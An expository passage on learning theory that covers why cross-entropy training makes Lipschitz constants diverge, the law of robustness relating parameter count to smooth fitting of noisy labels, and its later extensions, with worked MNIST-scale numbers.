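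Stability theory can also explain why a loss without a Lipschitz constant may generalise well. For smooth, non-negative, convex losses with a penalty of $\mu\|w\|^2$, Sutherland quotes the result that the expected gap is at most $48\beta/(\mu n)$ times the training loss if $\mu \ge 2\beta/n$. For the square loss $\frac12\|z-e_y\|^2$ on a linear classifier with inputs of length at most 1, $\beta = 1$. With $\mu = 0.01$ and 50,000 examples, the expected gap is then at most about a tenth of the training loss. As with the optimistic rates in the previous section, the reason is that smooth losses are nearly flat where the fit is good.

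## Does fitting the training data force a large Lipschitz constant?

With cross-entropy loss and no limit on the weights, the training loss can approach zero only if the network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit. This growth can come entirely from scaling up the network's outputs, which doesn't change the predicted classes. But even at a fixed scale, a network with too few parameters needs a large Lipschitz constant to fit noisy labels, a result known as the law of robustness.

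### Driving cross-entropy to zero

Take two training inputs with different labels at distance $D$ from each other, and let the average loss over all $n$ training examples be $\bar\ell$. No single example can then have a loss above $n\bar\ell$. Cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, where the softened margin $s$ is at most the margin $m$, so both inputs have a margin of at least $-\log(e^{n\bar\ell}-1)$. The two margins add up to at most $\sqrt2\Lambda D$, as the previous sections showed for $\Lambda = 1$. Therefore

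$$\Lambda \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt2}{D}\,\log\frac{1}{e^{n\bar\ell}-1},$$

and the right-hand side goes to infinity as $\bar\ell$ goes to zero.

Béthune and colleagues illustrate this with two points on a line, at −1 and 1, whose labels are also −1 and 1. The classifier computes the score $Wx+b$, so the network's Lipschitz constant is $W$. The best offset is $b=0$, which gives a loss of $\log(1+e^{-W})$ at both points.

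| Loss | Network constant $W$ | Distance from each point to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1 |

No finite $W$ minimises the loss. For deeper networks, Béthune and colleagues prove that at least one weight matrix must also grow without limit, and that the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 on every training example. Such probabilities can't be used to estimate how often the network is wrong.

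The divergence is slow, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 takes about 1,000 steps to bring $W$ from 0 to 6.9, and about a million to reach 13.8. Rounding can also stop it, because in 32-bit arithmetic $1+e^{-W}$ rounds to 1 once $W$ exceeds about 17. Béthune and colleagues think that slow optimisers and rounding errors explain why few practitioners have noticed the problem. In their experiment with a convolutional network on MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

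Either a penalty on the weights or label smoothing gives the problem a finite solution. With smoothed target probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the best $W$ in the two-point example is 2.94.

### Why the growth may be harmless

In the table, the boundary stays at 0 however large $W$ becomes, so an attacker has to move each point by 1. The certified radius also stays at 1, by the rescaling argument from the section on certified accuracy.

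The MNIST measurement is consistent with such a change of scale but doesn't establish it, because unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether the distances changed. If the network's Lipschitz constant grew fivefold and the margins only doubled, the certified radii would shrink by 60%.

The square loss has no such divergence. Its targets are fixed numbers, and a function that equals −1 at one point and 1 at another needs a slope of only $2/D$ between them. We can therefore ask whether fitting the data requires a large Lipschitz constant when the scale of the outputs is fixed.

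### The law of robustness

For many data sets, some function with a small Lipschitz constant fits every label. Suppose we draw 60,000 inputs from a Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions, scaled so that their typical length is 1. Two inputs are typically about 1.4 apart, and every pair is almost certainly more than 1 apart, so any assignment of labels −1 and 1 can be fitted by a function with Lipschitz constant below 2. However, representing that function may take a very large network.

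Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke made this precise in 2021. Their law of robustness applies to a class of functions with $p$ parameters and makes these assumptions:

- The labels and the outputs lie between −1 and 1.
- The labels are noisy. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label once the input is known, and it must be positive.
- The weights are bounded, and the outputs are Lipschitz in the weights.
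- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its mean:

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the input dimension and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $f$. The Gaussian above has $c = 1$, and mixtures of such distributions are also allowed. If the average squared error on the training data is at least $\varepsilon$ below the noise level, then with high probability, and up to logarithmic factors,

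$$L \;\gtrsim\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

About $n$ parameters are normally enough to fit $n$ labels, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 takes about $nd$ parameters.

### Why label noise matters

Without noise, the labels might follow a smooth and simple rule, and a small network could learn it at no cost. With noise, a training error below $\sigma^2$ is possible only if the network has memorised some of the noise. To see this, let $g(x)$ be the average label at $x$, and let $\zeta = y - g(x)$ be the noise. Then

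$$(y-f)^2 = \zeta^2 - 2\zeta(f-g) + (f-g)^2 .$$

Over the training data, $\zeta^2$ averages about $\sigma^2$, and the last term is never negative. So if the average error is at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$, $\zeta(f-g)$ must average at least about $\varepsilon/2$. Since $g$ doesn't depend on the noise in the sample, $\zeta g$ averages about zero, so $f$ itself must be correlated with the noise.

A smooth function chosen in advance is extremely unlikely to have such a correlation. With $d = 784$ and $L = 1$, isoperimetry keeps $f(x)$ within about 0.04 of its mean for most inputs, so $f$ varies little compared with the noise, which can be as large as 2. The probability that $f$ correlates this well with the noise on $n$ examples is at most about $\exp(-Cnd\varepsilon^2/L^2)$ for some constant $C$.

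Training searches a whole class of functions, which gives it many chances. Because the weights are bounded and the outputs are Lipschitz in them, a grid of about $e^{p\log(\cdot)}$ weight settings approximates every function in the class. Adding up the probabilities over the grid gives

$$\exp\!\left(p\log(\cdot) - C\,\frac{nd\varepsilon^2}{L^2}\right),$$

which is tiny unless $L$ is at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{nd/(p\log(\cdot))}$.

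### How large is the bound?

The table gives the value of the main expression for 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, the size of MNIST's training set, without the factor $\varepsilon$ and other constants. The last column gives a weaker bound that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves for arbitrary data distributions.

| Parameters | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | $\sqrt{n/p}$ |
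|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 1 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 0.24 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| 100 million | 0.7 | 0.024 |

These values are useful only for comparing sizes. If 1% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, the noise level is 0.04, and $\varepsilon$ can't be larger than that. The entry for one million parameters then falls from 6.9 to 0.27. Doubling the length of the inputs also halves the bound.

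Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version with explicit constants:

$$L \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{cQ}}, \qquad Q = p\log\frac{48WJ}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{16}{\delta}.$$

$W$ is the diameter of the set of allowed weights, $J$ is the Lipschitz constant of the outputs in the weights, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The theorem also requires $n\varepsilon^2 \ge 4096\log(16/\delta)$. For 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, this means $\varepsilon \ge 0.63$. Even with $\varepsilon = 0.7$, which requires two-class labels that are wrong about 23% of the time, and with the smallest allowed values $W = J = 1$ and $c = 1$, the lower bound for one million parameters is only 0.005. The bound exceeds 1 only for function classes with fewer than 20 parameters. The constants in the theorem were not optimised, so the Lipschitz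 constant actually needed could be much larger, but the theorem does not give a useful lower bound for an MNIST network.

The assumption about the inputs is also hard to check for images. As with the packing bound for 1-Lipschitz classifiers, the relevant dimension may be far smaller than the number of pixels. With 15 dimensions, the entry for one million parameters would be 0.95 instead of 6.9. Peter relaxes isoperimetry to a slower, exponential decay, but requires a limit on $Q/n$. For a mixture whose components have different constants $c$, Peter replaces the largest $c$ with the weighted average.

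Wu and colleagues also prove a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds for any number of parameters. The factor $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.01 for $d = 784$, but 3.0 for $d = 10$. In low dimensions, as $n$ grows, inputs eventually become so close together that no function can fit noisy labels smoothly, so a larger network doesn't help.

Cross-entropy training makes the weights grow, which conflicts with the limit on them. The limit enters the bound only through a logarithm, so moderate growth weakens the bound slightly. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. A network of this kind with $m$ hidden units that fits $n$ noisy labels must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to one logarithmic factor. This matches the general law, because such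 a network has about $md$ parameters. The proof uses a grid to cover the set of functions rather than the set of weights, since no grid can cover unbounded weights.

### From square loss to cross-entropy

Bubeck and Sellke used their law to explain an observation by Madry and co-workers, whose image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 became considerably more robust when they had more parameters. Those classifiers were trained with cross-entropy, however, and the main proof is for the square loss. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extend it to Bregman divergences, a family that includes both losses. Each member comes from a strictly convex function $\phi$:

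$$D_\phi(y,q) = \phi(y)-\phi(q)-\nabla\phi(q)\cdot(y-q).$$

With $\phi(q)=\|q\|^2$ this is the squared distance. With $\phi(q)=\sum_k q_k\log q_k$ and a one-hot label, it is $-\log q_y$, which is cross-entropy as a function of the predicted probabilities $q$.

For every Bregman divergence, the best prediction is the average label given the input. The lowest expected loss therefore depends only on the data, and it replaces $\sigma^2$ as the noise level. For cross-entropy, it is the average entropy of the label given the input. If a tenth of the labels in a ten-class problem are replaced at random, the true class has probability 0.91 and each other class has 0.01, so the lowest expected loss is 0.50. A network with a training loss of 0.01 is 0.49 below this noise level.

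Writing $\eta$ for the true label probabilities, Das and colleagues replace the expansion of the square with

$$D_\phi(y,q) = D_\phi(y,\eta)+D_\phi(\eta,q)-(y-\eta)\cdot\big(\nabla\phi(q)-\nabla\phi(\eta)\big).$$

The middle term is again non-negative, so the noise $y-\eta$ must correlate with $\nabla\phi(q)$. For cross-entropy, $\nabla\phi(q)$ is $\log q$ plus a constant, and $\log q$ equals the scores minus a number that is the same for every class. Both the constant and this number cancel because the entries of the noise sum to zero. A network that fits noisy labels under cross-entropy must therefore have scores that correlate with the noise.

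Das and colleagues state their general result for the network's output after softmax. With $K$ classes, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of this output is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{nd}/(K\sqrt p)$, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound also applies to the scores, because softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2 and the scores must therefore have at least twice the constant of the probabilities.

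A bound on the Lipschitz constant of the probabilities does not bound the Lipschitz constant of the scores. In the two-point example, the probability of the second class can rise linearly from 0 at $x=-1$ to 1 at $x=1$. Its slope is 1/2 and the loss at both points is zero, but the scores that produce it become infinitely steep towards the two points. The constant that diverges at the start of this section is therefore that of the scores, and the constant of the probabilities need not diverge.

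The theorem also requires $\phi$ to have a continuous gradient on the whole set of allowed outputs, but for cross-entropy this gradient is infinite where a probability is zero. Limiting the scores keeps the gradient finite, but a proof that uses the logarithm's steepest slope then gives a bound that is weaker by a large factor, as with clamped probabilities. Das and colleagues give a separate, stronger bound for cross-entropy.

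For the square loss with $K$ outputs, Peter reduces the dependence on the number of classes from a factor of $K$ to $\sqrt K$, and removes it if the noise is independent of the input. Label noise in classification usually depends on the input, because a blurred 4 is more likely to be labelled 9 than a clear 1 is.

### Replacing the constant with the distance to the boundary

Rescaling a classifier's scores changes their Lipschitz constant but not its predictions, so a lower bound on that constant has limited meaning. For example, the 1-Lipschitz network that fitted random labels on CIFAR-100 doesn't contradict the law, because its margins could be tiny.

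von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replace the constant with class stability, which is the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different prediction. It depends only on the predictions, so it also applies to networks whose scores are discontinuous. For a finite set of two-class classifiers, let $p$ be the logarithm of their number, which plays the role of the parameter count, and let $p \ge n$. If every classifier in the set has an expected error of at least $\varepsilon$, then with high probability those whose training error is $\varepsilon$ below the lowest expected error have a class stability of at most about

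$$\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}} ,$$

or a term of order $1/\sqrt d$ if that is larger. This version needs a mild condition on the shape of the classes; without it, the bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{p/n}$. The expression is the inverse of the one in the original law. For the MNIST-sized example, $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ is 0.15 at one million parameters and 1.5 at one hundred million.

On data from a single Gaussian, however, most points are close to the boundary of any balanced classifier. If a classifier assigns each of two labels to half of the inputs, its class stability is at most $0.8/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 for $d=784$, however many parameters it has. A class stability near 1 is possible only if the classifier predicts the same class everywhere except in small regions around memorised examples. Such a classifier would have poor accuracy on balanced classes. Class stability is more informative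 when the classes form separate clusters, and von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures.

For infinite sets of classifiers, class stability is not enough, because a tiny change in the weights can flip every prediction. With the score $w\tanh(x)$, this happens when $w$ changes from slightly above zero to slightly below. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use the average absolute score divided by the network's Lipschitz constant. This is the certified radius averaged over all predictions, right or wrong, and it obeys a similar bound.

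They tested the relationship with fully connected networks 128 to 2,048 units wide on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All the networks they analysed reached at least 99% training accuracy. To estimate class stability, they increased the size of an attack until the prediction changed. Stability rose with width and, unlike weight norms, followed the same trend as test accuracy. It also rose with width on MNIST for networks whose units output only 0 or 1 and whose scores have no Lipschitz constant.

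These results agree with the law but are a weak test of it, since actual stability need not rise when its upper limit rises with network size. The widest fully connected CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of $nd$, which is 154 million. The experiments therefore don't show what happens once a network is large enough for the law to permit a constant of order 1. The fully connected networks also reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

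### Robustness on new data

The law concerns how smoothly a network fits its training data. Bubeck and Sellke left open how this relates to robust generalisation, the question of whether a low loss under attack on training data implies a low loss under attack on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for the square loss. If the ordinary training loss is $\hat R$ and an attacker can move each input by up to $\rho$, the training loss under attack is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho)^2$. On new data, even the loss without an attack is at least $\sigma^2$. The gap under attack is therefore at least

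$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho\big)^2 .$$

With a noise level of 0.25, a training loss of 0.01, $L=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the gap is at least 0.21. A smooth network that has memorised noise looks robust on its training data but does much worse on new data. At $L=4$, the lower bound on the gap is zero, because the network may already be vulnerable on the training data.

More and colleagues combine this gap with an upper bound on the complexity of Lipschitz functions to recover the lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$. For functions with a low expected loss under attack, they get a bound that depends on $\rho$ and levels off as $n$ grows, at 4 for the values above. They conclude that the order of the Lipschitz constant changes at this local scale. But these functions still fit the ordinary training data below the noise level, so the bound of order $n^{1/d}$ still applies to them. The Lipschitz constants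 of the networks need not depend on $\rho$ just because the new bound does. More and colleagues leave experiments and the extension to cross-entropy to future work.

### Large size is necessary but not sufficient

Under its assumptions, the law rules out a smooth fit by a small network, but it doesn't imply that a large network will fit smoothly. Shmalo constructs a two-layer ReLU network with $2n$ hidden units that fits the labels with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 when the inputs are high-dimensional and well separated. For 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, this network has about 94 million parameters, twice $nd$. So a network of roughly the size the law predicts can fit the labels smoothly, but training may find a different solution.

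Bombari and co-workers, cited by Peter and by von Berg and colleagues, showed that robustness depends on the type of model. Random features models, which keep the first layer at its random initial values and train only the output weights, remained sensitive to perturbations regardless of model size. Models based on the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network by a linear function of its weights near their initial values, became robust at about $nd$ parameters when the activation treated positive and negative inputs alike. It is still unclear whether gradient descent favours smooth solutions in ordinary deep networks.

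The law also doesn't apply if the network hasn't fitted the noise. In the ten-class example, where a tenth of the labels are replaced at random, a small network whose training stops at a loss of 0.50 can have a low Lipschitz constant and still predict the true class of every image.
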